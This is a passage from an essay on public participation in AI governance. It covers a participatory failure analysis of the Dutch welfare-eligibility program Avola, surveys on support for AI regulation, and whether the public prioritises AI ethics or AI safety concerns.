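Capture by the sponsor is the hardest of these problems to solve, as EPFL's role in the Swiss assembly suggests. Snohomish's organisers had an outside body evaluate their process, which should help expose a biased briefing. They could also have let the sponsor's critics choose some of the speakers.

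### Mapping how a welfare system could fail

Some researchers have tried to bring outsiders into the technical analysis. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) combined mapping workshops with system-theoretic process analysis, a method from industries such as aviation and energy. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone gave the wrong instruction, or none, often because the information they needed had not reached them.

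They applied it to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola follows rules taken from the law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes the program in a public register of its algorithms.

The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as an eligible person going without benefits. The next step is to map who controls what. The map shows instructions passing down from politicians to managers to caseworkers, and the information, such as complaints and error reports, that should pass back up. The researchers drew a first version, mainly from the register, and took it to two workshops, one attended by city staff and the other by staff from campaign groups and from the ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the city.

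Participants corrected the map on their own for 40 minutes and together for another 40. The campaigners added places where people can complain, such as the courts and the data protection authority, which the register had left out. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software.

The analysts then ask how each instruction on the map could cause a loss if it were missing, mistaken or badly timed. For example, a caseworker might accept Avola's recommendation to refuse a claim when the recommendation is based on out-of-date records.

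The last step is to work out how that could happen. The caseworker may be in a hurry, may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing, and may assume that software that applies the law cannot be wrong. Any complaint from the claimant goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody collates these complaints, nobody tells the developer that a rule is faulty, and the next claimant gets the same refusal. Ministers made a similar mistake in the Dutch childcare scandal.

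The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, so this failure is hypothetical. But the city did not track the program's errors, so it could not know whether they were "so marginal that no number can be attached", as it claimed in its own assessment.

The study by De Troya and colleagues was a joint analysis by different kinds of professionals more than by experts and lay people. None of the eight participants had developed Avola, and none took part as a benefit claimant. The researchers deliberately chose intermediaries because people who have suffered an injustice often need expert help to prove it. A claimant could still have improved the map, perhaps by pointing out that the city's letters go to a flat she left months ago. The ombudsman's staff contributed least, and one of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection"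 on the map. De Troya and colleagues do not report that the city changed Avola or the register as a result.

### What people say in surveys

Most people who answer surveys want governments to control AI more tightly. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of respondents in Britain in 2025 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. In the questionnaire EPFL sent out before its assembly, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to control AI's development strictly.

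Americans also say they would accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was provably safe and controllable, and that 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

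The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its question made caution an easy answer, since few people will say they want an unsafe machine. Gallup's result is more persuasive because its partner, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, had no obvious reason to want that answer, and because the question mentioned a downside to caution. But "more slowly" is vague, and a respondent who imagines waiting another year for a better phone may answer differently from one who imagines waiting for a cancer drug.

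Deliberation might weaken this support, but learning about a technology doesn't always shift opinion in the same direction. Hillary Moralez, one of the Snohomish members, arrived hoping to "stop everything" but came to see how AI could help with translation. The Swiss participants thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics, yet they asked politicians to hurry, and none of their 20 proposals called for a pause. GM Nation's small groups, however, became more worried as they learned.

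### Ethics, safety or neither

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. If the public also cares more about present harms, wider participation should favour AI ethics. The Snohomish recommendations on transparency, privacy and human oversight are only weak evidence for this, because the county had asked about its own software, such as a program for answering email, and few people would worry about losing control of that.

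The Swiss questionnaire is more informative because it asked about both kinds of danger:

| Concern | Share very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as hacking | 81% |
| Telling real information from AI-generated content | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

Loss of control, probably the best-known concern of AI safety, ranked fourth, and bias, probably the best-known concern of AI ethics, ranked last. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI got almost the same support as ethical guidelines and transparency, and data protection got more than either. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, so small differences mean little.

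AI ethics researchers could reasonably object to settling priorities this way. Biased decisions mostly harm minorities, and most respondents in a survey of the whole population won't expect to be harmed by them. A random sample of 40 has the same weakness. The British study, which sought out communities that AI research often overlooks, was better suited to finding such harms, though it could not show how common they are.

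There is also good evidence that the public can worry about both catastrophic risks and present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. The two could still compete for attention among officials, who have to divide budgets.

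Wider participation would therefore probably give each field some of what it wants. AI safety researchers would find support for strict limits on the most powerful systems, and AI ethics researchers would find support for privacy, openness and decisions made by humans. But people who can choose their own issues also raise some that neither field has prioritised. The Swiss assembly, for example, wanted more money for theatres, sports clubs and the scouts so that people would keep meeting each other.
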